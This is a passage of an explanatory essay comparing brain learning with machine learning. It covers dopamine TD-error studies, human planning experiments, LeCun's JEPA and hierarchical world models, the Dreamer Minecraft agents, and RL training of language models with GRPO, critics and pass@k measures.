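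Nobody can run the full experiment, and the human evidence is hard to interpret. Getting from stone tools to science took huge numbers of people thousands of generations, with feedback from the physical world to correct their mistakes. Their success shows that groups of human brains can do open-ended research without a teacher. It is weaker evidence about how efficient any single brain is, because most people who ever lived invented nothing that we still use.

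### Dopamine and the TD error

The brain could still do something like RL even if Byrnes's account is wrong in its details. The best-known evidence for this comes from dopamine neurons, which sit deep in the brain and send signals to the striatum and the cortex. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the activity of these neurons in monkeys with the TD error, the signal that trained the critic in the corridor example.

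In a typical experiment, a light comes on and a moment later the monkey gets juice. In this example, the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting. At first the critic predicts no reward, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After enough trials, the critic gives the light a value of 1. The monkey can't tell when the light will come on, so the light now produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, because the critic predicted it. If the experimenter withholds the juice, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

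| | TD error at the light | TD error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning, juice given | 0 | +1 |
| After learning, juice given | +1 | 0 |
| After learning, juice withheld | +1 | −1 |

The neurons followed this pattern. They fired in a burst when the juice was unexpected, but after training they fired in response to the light and hardly reacted to the juice. When the juice failed to arrive, their firing rate dropped below normal at the moment the juice was due.

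This is good evidence that brains use a signal like the temporal-difference (TD) error in Sutton and Barto's textbook. It doesn't support the idea that the brain's algorithm is better, because ordinary RL programs compute the same error. If people learn Ms. Pac-Man faster than EfficientZero does, the TD error doesn't explain why.

Other dopamine results fit Byrnes's more elaborate version. Young songbirds memorise an older bird's song and then practise it thousands of times. According to Asterisk, some of their dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came out closer to the memorised song or further from it. When a male sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The bird learns by comparing its own singing with a memory, without an external reward such as a game score. It does need an instinct to copy the older bird's song, and founders have no comparable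 instinct for what makes a good company.

Fruit flies have about 20 types of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of the region where flies learn associations. Byrnes would expect an arrangement like this if brains train many Assessors on separate signals. Even so, the essay calls his theory "far from validated in its details" and says that testing it properly would probably require large brain-mapping projects. Its writer is a sympathetic critic, having argued since 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals.

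### How people plan in the laboratory

The two-step task, an experiment with two stages of choices, comes from a 2011 study by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues. In the usual version, each first-stage option leads to its own second stage 70 percent of the time and to the other option's second stage 30 percent of the time. Suppose someone picks option X, lands in the second stage that usually follows option Y, and wins, which raises her estimate of that second stage's value by 0.2. If she plans with a model, Y's value rises by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and X's by only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so Y becomes more attractive relative to X. A simple model-free learner would credit X instead.

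People's choices looked like a mixture of model-free and model-based learning, but Kuperwajs and colleagues describe doubts about both parts of that conclusion. Some researchers argue that a more sophisticated model-free learner could produce the behaviour that looks model-based. Others argue that the apparently model-free choices come from people who are planning but have misunderstood how the task works. Some of the planning may happen before the moment of choice, since people also run simulations when they receive a reward and while they rest between trials.

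The task can distinguish simple model-free learning from planning, but it can't distinguish the brain's algorithm from MuZero's. A standard model-based agent would easily handle two stages with two options each.

More revealing experiments have tested how far ahead people plan. In one, participants watched a lattice of disks scroll down a touchscreen and traced the path with the largest total reward. Their choices fitted a model that planned several steps ahead. When the computation became too demanding, they planned fewer steps ahead or updated their plans less often, but their planning stayed as precise.

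In a variant of noughts and crosses where players need four in a row, experts planned more deeply than novices. The evidence from chess is more mixed. In 1946, Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while choosing a move, and found no difference in how stronger and weaker players searched. Stronger players were better at remembering positions, which suggests that they recognise patterns. Later experiments made people play under time pressure or while counting backwards, and this hurt experts more than novices, as you would expect if experts also rely on search. Machines mastered chess decades ago, but Kuperwajs and colleagues conclude that there is still no theory of how people plan in it.

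People also seem to choose when to think hard. In a study of millions of online chess games, players spent longer on positions where planning was more useful, and stronger players did this more. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move, however obvious the move was. But engineers know how to remove this difference. The Neural Dynamics and Control Group at Cambridge built a neural network that can either act or pause to imagine a sequence of its own actions. In a navigation task, it learned to plan when planning was worth the time. Its planning accounted for variation in how long people think, and the imagined sequences closely resembled activity recorded from rodents' brains.

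That activity occurs in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, cells there represent places further along one path and then the other. Byrnes takes this as support for the idea that the brain compares thoughts in sequence, and it does closely resemble the example of the gym and the café. But the activity sweeps forward along each path, as it also would if the brain were simulating each path step by step. The Cambridge model makes this second interpretation plausible. If the interpretation is right, the brain has more in common with existing planning programs than Byrnes thinks.

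Brain recordings from people are also consistent with both readings. Some show rapid sequences, with 40 to 200 milliseconds between simulated steps. Others show a slower process of about 800 milliseconds per step, which is probably closer to what deliberate planning feels like. A step in these experiments can be larger than a single movement. People group situations into clusters and plan between them, and in some models, one step covers many small actions. This is good evidence that people plan at more than one scale, as Byrnes's account requires. But the tasks are mostly simple ones that people learn quickly, and nobody has recorded a person's brain throughout the time they spent planning a project that takes years.

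### A simple task that defeats the simple models

A newer experiment challenges the standard picture of human learning with a task that involves no planning. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026), Eckstein, Summerfield, Daw and colleagues had 862 people choose repeatedly among four options, each of which paid between 1 and 100 points. The payoffs drifted over the 150 trials of each block, so the best option could change.

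Psychologists usually explain behaviour in such tasks with a model that keeps one running estimate per option and moves it part of the way towards each new payoff. The model retains earlier payoffs only as part of the current estimate. Eckstein and colleagues looked for the best model of this type, including versions in which old values fade or choices tend to repeat. They then tested how well it predicted the choices of people whose data they hadn't used to fit it, and compared it with increasingly flexible neural networks.

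| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Best standard RL model | 60.6% |
| Same structure, but free to learn any update rule | 60.8% |
| Also takes the values of the other options into account | 65.4% |
| Has a separate memory of past rewards and choices | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | 68.3% |

The second and third rows of the table are the most important to the argument. Replacing the update rule with a network that could learn any rule made almost no difference, and the network learned nearly the same rule as the textbook one. So the standard model falls short because one running estimate per option and a record of the last choice hold too little information about the past, not because of its update rule.

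People were more likely to choose an option a third time if it had given them 40 points and then 60 than if it had given them 80 and then 60, as if they expected the rise to continue. The standard model does the opposite because it keeps a running estimate of each option's payoff. If that estimate starts at 50 and moves halfway to each new payoff, it goes to 45 and then 52.5 after payoffs of 40 and 60, but to 65 and then 62.5 after 80 and 60. People also stuck with one option for long stretches and then tried all four in turn, and only the model with a separate memory reproduced this habit well.

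In that model, the memory holds information about recent rewards and how rewarding the whole game has been, and it changes how strongly the model reacts to the next reward. The model assigns values to options without computing the difference between expected and received points. This suggests that TD errors are only part of how people learn from rewards. It doesn't contradict the dopamine recordings, since Eckstein and colleagues measured choices rather than neural activity.

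The result fits Byrnes's view that textbook RL describes people poorly. His account could accommodate the result, because Assessors could score a thought like "this one is on the way up", but he didn't predict it. The model that matched people best is built from recurrent networks, which engineers have used for decades. If people learn this task the way that model does, their learning here requires nothing beyond current technology.

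The experiment has other limits. Each choice affected only the points the person received immediately, so there was nothing to plan. Participants got the same pay however well they did. Eckstein and colleagues fitted one model to everybody, and they say differences between people may explain some of the memory model's advantage, although their checks suggest these differences don't explain all of it. The study also can't show whether the human method is better, because it scored models on how well they predicted people, and a program that earned more points than the participants could have done badly on that measure.

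### An algorithm without a benchmark score

The main objection to Byrnes's view is that the brain's learning algorithm can't be tested, because nobody can write it down. Anyone can check EfficientZero's score in Ms. Pac-Man or try to beat it, but a person's score reflects both the brain's algorithm and everything that person learned before playing. Because nobody can run the algorithm from scratch, a critic can attribute any human advantage to prior knowledge.

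Byrnes answers that human brains can found companies and invent sciences, so some algorithm can do these things, whether or not anyone has described it. To the objection that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now, he replies that valuable ideas sometimes go undiscovered for a long time. Suitcases went without wheels for years. Another of his examples in *Foom & Doom 1* is causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it.

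In the same essay, he expects language models to help researchers find the next paradigm only in the way search engines and programming libraries do. That became harder to believe in 2026, when a language model disproved the unit distance conjecture. However, finding a new learning algorithm is a much less well-defined problem.

The existence proof establishes less than Byrnes needs. It shows that open-ended achievement is possible for a physical system, which few people in this debate deny. It doesn't show whether the brain's method is unlike anything engineers have, or is a familiar method with more data, better instincts and a longer training run. By Byrnes's own standard, a correct and complete theory of the cortex would let someone build a simulation that does what people do. His theory hasn't produced one either, and he doesn't claim that it has, since he calls the algorithm "yet-to-be-invented".

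Parts of the account are still testable. If neuroscientists mapped the striatum and found only a few kinds of training signal where Byrnes expects hundreds, he would have to give up the Thought Assessors in their present form. A working agent that judged whole thoughts, started from random weights and learned new games as fast as adults do would be much stronger evidence in his favour. He isn't trying to build one because he thinks it would be very dangerous, and he hopes that the people who are trying keep failing until someone knows how to make it safe.

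## The view that agents should plan with learned world models

The people Byrnes hopes will fail include Yann LeCun, David Silver and Richard Sutton. They think the remaining work is to build good versions of familiar parts, such as world models, critics and planning, and combine them. They don't think this requires an undiscovered algorithm.

LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a way to assemble ideas that, he says, other people had almost all formulated already. Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) argues that today's technology is a strong enough foundation if researchers choose the right algorithms. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, investors have put more than $1 billion each into LeCun's AMI Labs and Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, although Ineffable has no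 product and AMI Labs had no plans for revenue when it raised the money.

### LeCun's design

LeCun points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. He thinks she can do this because she already has a world model. After years of watching things move, she knows that a car will skid if it takes a bend too fast, so she doesn't have to crash to find out. He concludes that a machine should also do most of its learning by observation, before anyone gives it a task.

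In his design, a perception module estimates the current state of the world, and an actor proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts what would follow, and a cost module turns the prediction into one number, which is high if the outcome is bad. The actor adjusts the sequence to lower this number, carries out the first action or two, and starts again. Engineers have long controlled machines this way and call it model-predictive control.

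Part of the cost is hardwired, like pain or hunger, and a critic learns to predict the rest. These components are close to the ones Byrnes lists, and the hardwired cost corresponds to his Steering Subsystem. The two men disagree mainly about whether anyone knows how to train the components.

LeCun's answer for the world model is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A program that predicts video pixel by pixel wastes effort on details such as the movement of every leaf. A JEPA instead has an encoder that turns each frame into a list of numbers, $z$, and a predictor $F$ that estimates the next list from the current one and the action $a$. Training reduces the error

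$$\|F(z_t,a_t)-z_{t+1}\|^2$$

The encoder could bring this error to zero by producing the same numbers for every frame, which would make the model useless. Engineers prevent this by adding a second term to the training objective that forces the numbers for different frames to spread out.

Unlike MuZero's model, a JEPA needs no reward, so the same model can serve many goals. To plan, the system encodes a picture of the finished task as $g$ and searches for the actions whose predicted final state is closest to $g$. This works when the desired result can be photographed, as with a tidy table, but not for a goal like founding a successful company.

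### Small errors, large steps

If a world model has an independent 1 percent chance of error at each step, a hundred-step forecast is entirely correct only about 37 percent of the time. If each step instead covers ten of the original ones, the forecast takes only ten steps, and a model that is right 97 percent of the time per step gets all ten right about 74 percent of the time, since 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74. Using larger steps makes the whole forecast more reliable as long as each one is right more than about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰), compared with 99 percent for each small step.

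Large steps also shrink the search, because ten choices in a row allow vastly fewer sequences than a hundred.

This calculation treats all forecasts with any mistake as equally bad. Many mistakes are harmless, such as getting the position of a robot's leg slightly wrong. Others grow, because one bad prediction can lead to a state unlike anything in the training data, where the next prediction will probably be worse. Replanning from a new observation after every action helps a lot, because an error in the fiftieth predicted step then does no damage unless it changes the first action.

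The sum also leaves out the errors a planner makes when it searches with an imperfect model. Suppose one plan in a thousand would work, and the model wrongly predicts that 1 percent of the others would work too. The planner will then find about ten bad plans for every good one, and a more thorough search will find more of the bad ones. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) cites recent analyses in which long plans fail even when the predictions are perfect, because the search is too large for its budget or the planning objective is a poor guide.

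The objective can mislead a planner when the task is to move a cup. If the goal is a picture of the cup in a new place, the arm must first move away from that place to fetch the cup. A planner that only measures its distance from the goal scores this move as worse.

In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), researchers at Meta and several universities tested a fix on a real robot arm. Their system, HWM, has one world model for short steps and another for long ones. The upper planner finds a route to the state shown in a goal picture. The first state it predicts along that route becomes the target for the lower planner, which works out the arm's movements. Adding the upper level raised the arm's success rate from 0 to 70 percent at picking up and placing a cup, from 0 to 60 percent with a box, and from 30 to 70 percent at opening and closing drawers.

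The researchers also varied the distance to the goal in Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position:

| Steps between start and goal | Success with one level | Success with two levels |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 89% |
| 50 | 55% | 78% |
| 75 | 17% | 61% |

The second level hardly matters for short tasks but makes a huge difference for longer ones, as expected from the arithmetic. These tasks are long only by comparison, though. On the real arm, the upper model learned from stretches of movement lasting at most four seconds.

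HWM describes the world with the same kind of numbers at both levels. LeCun had proposed that each higher level should have its own, more abstract description, and his group built such a system in *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026). *H-JEPA* trains a stack of JEPAs in which each level predicts twice as far ahead per step as the one below. In tests on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, the upper levels kept the robot's position and lost the details of its legs, although the training data did not label either as important. The legs swing back and forth too fast to predict far ahead, so the training favours dropping those details.

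Planning with one level, the robot reached the goal in 18 percent of trials. Two levels raised that to 39 percent and three to 73 percent, with less computation than one level needed. A fourth level lowered it to 63 percent. When Zhang and colleagues planned with only the bottom level of the three-level model but measured distance to the goal using the top level's abstract descriptions, the robot succeeded in 22 percent of trials, so abstraction alone helped little. A three-level version of HWM did a little more than half as well as H-JEPA, so in this maze the robot needed both the large steps and the abstraction.

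The results were weaker elsewhere. In Push-T, the three-level system did badly, probably because the recordings were too short to give the upper levels enough training data. In the object-handling tasks, the upper levels discarded little detail, because nothing in those scenes changed much faster than the rest.

A more worrying failure occurred on DROID, a set of recordings of people operating robot arms in many different places. The background was easier to predict than the arm, so the encoder represented the background but not the arm, and planning performance fell to zero. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by also training the network to predict the action between two consecutive states. They compared the planned movements with the recorded human ones and left control of a physical robot to future work.

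The DROID failure suggests that, in general, what is easy to predict may not be what matters. A new company's office address is much easier to predict than a rival's product launch, but a planner that kept only the address would be of little use to the company.

These systems also need a lot of search. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), H-JEPA's planner starts with 25 to 800 possible action sequences at each level and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds. WARP-JEPA replaces those rounds with a network that proposes plans in one pass, then uses the world model to help pick the best. AlphaZero's actor reduces search in a similar way.

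### Dreamer's imagined practice

Dreamer uses its world model for practice and doesn't search when it acts. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3, which used the same settings for more than 150 tasks. Training starts from a moment in recorded play. The actor picks an action, the world model predicts the result and the reward, and they repeat this for about 16 steps. The critic then estimates the value of what follows.

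Say the critic gives the starting moment a value of 4, and the imagined steps bring no reward but end in a state that it values at 5. With Dreamer's discount of 0.997 per step, that is worth about 4.77 at the start. The path turned out 0.77 better than the critic expected, so training makes its actions more likely and raises the critic's estimate. (The full method averages over shorter and longer stretches of the path.)

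This is a clever way to limit compounding error. If each step is predicted with 99 percent accuracy, a 16-step forecast is entirely correct about 85 percent of the time, and the critic estimates the rewards after that. But the method then depends on the critic's accuracy, and the critic's estimates don't reach very far ahead either.

Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer on a hard task, finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft. The player has to collect wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, make better tools and dig deep underground, in a world that is different every time. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps at the game's 20 steps per second. Sixteen steps are less than a second of play, and with Dreamer's discount, a reward one minute away counts for about 3 percent as much as an immediate one. The reward for the diamond alone could hardly have guided the early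 steps, but the agent also received a reward for each of 11 earlier milestones, from the first log to the iron pickaxe.

All ten DreamerV3 training runs found at least one diamond without human examples, and each needed only one graphics processor for nine days. Earlier agents had needed human recordings or a planned series of lessons. But by the end of training, DreamerV3 found a diamond in only 0.4 percent of episodes.

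Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned to play Minecraft from recordings of people playing, without practising in the game itself (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). It first learned to predict the video, then learned to imitate the players, and then improved by RL inside its own predictions.

| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 100 million steps of its own play, about 1,400 hours | 2,541 hours of recorded human play |
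| Controls | Simplified | Mouse and keyboard |
| Longest test episode | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Help with subgoals | Rewards for 12 milestones | Rewards for 20 tasks, and a fixed order of tasks to follow |
| Episodes with a diamond | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 percent of episodes and an iron one in 29 percent. About one in forty of the episodes with an iron pickaxe ended with a diamond. The differences in the table make the two diamond rates hard to compare, but neither agent found diamonds reliably.

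Dreamer 4 provides some support for LeCun's idea that machines should learn mostly by watching. Hafner and colleagues trained a version of the model on all 2,541 hours of video but included the players' key presses for only 100 of those hours. On two measures of how well the model predicted the effects of actions, this version achieved 85 and 100 percent of the benefit of training with all the key presses.

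Dreamer 4's world model makes consistent predictions for only 9.6 seconds, however, so it may change things that have been out of view for longer. The agent also didn't have to work out that it needed wood before stone, because its designers gave it the tasks in order. Dreamer 4 is strong evidence that an agent can learn skills in imagination, but not that it can plan the order in which to use them.

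### Learning which steps to take

Silver and Sutton want agents to find such plans for themselves. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they expect agents to have one long stream of experience, in which lessons from one month are still useful the next. These agents would act directly on the world, learn from measurable results, and plan with a world model that they keep correcting. A health assistant, for example, might predict how recommending a local gym would change its user's sleep and heart rate, then compare the prediction with what happened.

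Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. Mathematics is a convenient case because the checker is never wrong. Silver and Sutton admit that earlier RL agents didn't move from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. They propose building rewards from signals such as profit, exam results or carbon dioxide levels, and adjusting them with feedback from users. Critics dispute whether that would be safe.

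Sutton made a more specific proposal, called OaK for "Options and Knowledge", in a talk later in 2025. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as "walk until you reach the station". The agent first picks a feature of its experience that might be worth bringing about, such as being at the station. It makes bringing about that feature a subtask, learns an option that does so, and learns a model of where the option leads and what reward comes along the way. It then plans with these models, keeps the features that prove useful and replaces the others.

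HWM and H-JEPA get their large steps by looking further ahead in time, and Dreamer 4 got its subgoals from people. An OaK agent would invent its own subgoals and combine them into larger ones, which is much closer to what a founder does. But OaK, as Sutton presented it, was a research plan, and no system ran the whole loop. It also depends on neural networks that can keep learning for a lifetime without getting worse at learning, which Sutton regards as an unsolved problem.

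LeCun wants a machine to spend as much time as possible watching, because acting in the real world is slow and dangerous, while Silver and Sutton think that new knowledge comes mainly from acting. Progress on robots so far has needed some of both watching and acting.

### Robots, and what lies beyond them

In *SOMBRL*, Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) taught a radio-controlled car a fast parking manoeuvre in 20 real attempts. Their agent learns a model of how the car moves and estimates how uncertain the model's predictions are. It gets extra reward for trying things where the predictions are uncertain, so it doesn't waste attempts on what it has already learned. Twenty attempts is about as few as a person might need, which counts against the idea that RL always requires enormous experience, although the car has a simple body and a clear goal.

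Robots that handle objects are harder to train. Paxton (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, writes that RL has yet to deliver strong results for them, partly because accurate simulators are hard to build. He describes a method by Joseph Amigo and Rooholla Khorrambahkt that trains the robot's policy inside a learned world model instead. The policy then worked on real pushing and grasping tasks without further training.

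Other groups have removed the need for a goal picture. In *Grounded World Model* (2026), a real robot arm followed instructions such as "pick up the drink" in 55 of 60 trials. Each trial required only one action, either picking up an object or placing one.

None of these results involves a task nearly as open-ended as founding a company. The robot tasks take place on a tabletop or a small patch of floor, and someone else chooses the goal. Companies use world models to train self-driving cars, as Transformer notes, but driving is one task with fairly clear rules. Nobody in these programmes has shown an agent that uses a learned world model to plan a project lasting weeks, predict how customers or employees will react, or decide which goal is worth pursuing. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, a 2019 language model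 that could write passable paragraphs but little else. His comparison suggests that world models are still limited but could improve quickly, as language models did after GPT-2.

### Do language models already have world models?

Critics of this programme reply that researchers don't need to build a world model separately, because a network that predicts text well enough will form one. They often cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found a representation of the board in the model's internal activity.

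In a later, less reassuring study, language models gave almost flawless driving directions in New York City, but the street map implied by their internal activity contained nonsensical routes and impossible geography. So a model can predict well on familiar routes without having a map reliable enough for planning. That is a serious weakness when a street is closed, and a new company constantly faces similar unexpected obstacles. Both experiments used models far smaller than today's, so they show what can happen but provide little evidence about how good the best current models' world models are.

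Hafner and colleagues made a more direct comparison in Minecraft. They also trained an agent that started from Gemma 3, a model pretrained on text and images. It made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent of episodes, while Dreamer 4 made one in 29 percent. Some of Dreamer 4's advantage came from its imagined practice, but its world model was also a better starting point than Gemma 3 when both agents only imitated the players. Learning from video seems to help with skills that depend on seeing and moving.

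The approaches can also work together. The robot in *World Action Planner* (2026) combines a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, with a learned world model. After the researchers adapted the world model using only ten exploratory attempts, the robot succeeded in 70 percent of trials at one task and 60 percent at another.

The critics' argument is most convincing in the case of a founder. She mostly has to predict how people, contracts and money will behave, and text contains far more about those than videos of robot arms do. A language model's training data includes accounts of thousands of price rises and how customers reacted.

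Silver and Sutton would answer that reading isn't enough. They point out that a system that had learned only from human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that people got past such ideas by running experiments. But this objection applies only to a model that doesn't run experiments. An agent built on a language model can raise the price for a few customers, look at the sales figures and revise its prediction.

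## The view that language models trained by reinforcement are closing the gap

Supporters of language models think an agent that tests a price and learns from the sales figures can be built without a new kind of learning system. In their view, pretraining gives the model knowledge of customers and contracts, RL teaches it to use that knowledge to finish tasks, and it plans by writing out its reasoning before it acts.

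AlphaZero's method needs a short list of possible moves, which is a problem outside games, and pretraining helps with it. A language model's moves are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible strings of ten tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. A model that started from random weights would almost never write a correct proof by chance, so it would have no reward to learn from. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that some of a pretrained model's guesses are sensible enough to earn a reward.

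In one of their examples of planning in writing, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that had been pretrained but not trained with RL, was asked how many people in a town of 900 own all four objects on a list. It first got −88/3, wrote that the number couldn't be negative, and started again. Its second attempt also failed, but its third gave the correct answer, 73. RL makes this behaviour much more common. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that a later model, Qwen3-4B, wrote "Wait" about 0.3 times per answer before RL and 5.7 after, and that its answers became twice as long.

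Steps in this kind of planning can be as small as "add 437 and 468" or as large as "find a customer before hiring", whereas every step in MuZero's search was one joystick action. This planning also resembles Byrnes's picture of a brain that proposes a thought, judges it and moves on to another, though Byrnes thinks language models still get most of their ability from imitation.

Laboratories have been extending reinforcement learning (RL) from single answers to longer tasks. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes RL on more than 10,000 real software engineering problems, as well as on command-line tasks and multi-step web searches.

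Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, adds an argument about timing for people who still expect a new paradigm. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that gives something that has lasted $a$ years a chance of $a/(a+x)$ of lasting another $x$. The transformer, the network design behind language models, is nine years old, so the rule gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25 percent chance within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 percent after about five years. He thinks the laboratories could then train the new system quickly because they already have the computers.

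The result depends heavily on how old the mistaken idea is. If researchers had to replace something as old as the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, the same formula would give a 25 percent chance of a new paradigm within about 20 years. Even if Alexander is right that the wait will be short, that doesn't show that a new paradigm is unnecessary. To show that, supporters have to rely on what RL does to language models.

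### How eight answers become a training signal

RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the checker gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer, which measures how much better it did than the group:

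$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar r$ is the group's mean and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training makes every token of the correct answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how far each update can go.

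| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

GRPO gives a rare success a large advantage, which is sensible, but it spreads that advantage equally over every token in the answer. If the answer about the 900 residents had come up in training, GRPO would have rewarded the steps that led to −88/3 people as strongly as the steps that led to 73. When an answer is wrong, GRPO also makes all of its steps less likely, even if the first page was excellent. This partly evens out because good steps appear more often in correct answers, but that takes many attempts.

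When all eight answers fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, like the learner in the corridor that never gets past room C. All eight fail in about 17 percent of groups if the model solves the problem 20 percent of the time, and in about 92 percent if it solves it 1 percent of the time.

### Dropping the critic, and bringing it back

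GRPO replaces the learned critic with the group's average reward, which estimates how well the model does on this problem. This estimate applies only at the start of the answer. In the corridor, the critic produced a learning signal at room B before the learner had reached the goal, but GRPO has no such signal halfway through a proof.

Laboratories used to train language models with a critic, using the algorithm Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, write that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek's R1 model learned to reason well without one. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the critic has to be about as large as the model it trains, which roughly doubles memory and computation. The critic also becomes unstable when the only reward is a 1 or a 0 at the end.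 Averaging eight answers is simpler and takes less memory and computation, as long as the model can attempt the same problem eight times.

That condition is easy to meet in mathematics but harder to meet in long tasks that use tools. Some attempts finish in minutes and others take far longer, so the group isn't complete until the slowest attempt ends, and by then the model that wrote the early answers is out of date. In a real setting there may be only one attempt, since a founder can't restart a company the way a player can restart a game.

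In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore returned to using a critic. Their method, SAO, trains on one attempt per problem. It first trains the critic on a large amount of data, then updates it twice for each update of the actor. With the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B, SAO scored 97.3 percent on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 93.5 percent for GRPO with the same stabilising changes. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, SAO reached 29.8 percent and GRPO 27.0, both starting from 23.0. Z.ai used SAO to train GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion parameters.

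SAO's critic is not publicly available, and *Li²SAO* (2026) tested a lighter version without the extensive early training. This version did worse than GRPO on problems with a single answer but better on tasks with many steps. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. In mathematics, the best critic-based version scored 2 to 3 points higher than GRPO with only 4 or 16 attempts per update, but GRPO had caught up by 1,024. On command-line tasks of up to 64 turns, the critic-based method scored up to 5.9 points higher with 128 or 512 attempts per update, and the methods performed equally at 2,048. Using a critic with 128 attempts per update gave about the same result as 512 attempts without one, in roughly a quarter of the computing time.

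Wei and colleagues attribute this to noise. A single reward at the end gives less information about each action as the number of actions grows, and a critic recovers some of that lost information. However, their language-model experiments used models with only 3 and 4 billion parameters, and the maths and command-line tasks differed in more than length.

Other work aims to make critics more reliable. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports that training with a carefully designed critic and one answer per problem matches or beats group-based training on models of 1.5 and 30 billion parameters. *EVPO* (2026) gives a test for when to use a critic, because one whose errors vary more than the rewards does harm. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) has the critic write out its reasoning before estimating the value, as the actor already does before answering.

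So the lack of a critic was an engineering choice, and people who cite it as proof that language models need a new architecture are relying on how models were trained in 2025. The newer results do support the idea, shared by Byrnes and LeCun, that a critic becomes more useful as tasks get longer. But several of these critics had information that a critic of a founder's business plan would not have. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the critic was given a solution in the mathematics runs and the hidden tests in the command-line runs.

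### Does RL add ability, or only reliability?

A model that answers correctly more often after RL may have learned something new. It may also have been able to find the answer all along, one time in fifty. Researchers separate the two with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If its chance on one attempt is $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

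Suppose a test has two problems and the pretrained model, or base model, solves each in 2 percent of attempts. Its pass@1, the average chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is 2 percent. Its pass@256, the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, is 99.4 percent. If RL raises the success rate on the first problem to 60 percent and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 30 percent because the model is more reliable on average, but pass@256 falls to 50 percent because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

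Yue and colleagues found this pattern almost everywhere they looked. They compared models before and after RL in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, mainly using versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
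|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 at least once. After RL, the model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Five other RL algorithms, including PPO, which uses a critic, gave similar results. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger model's written answers, raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the RL they tested made models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but did not enable them to find new ones.

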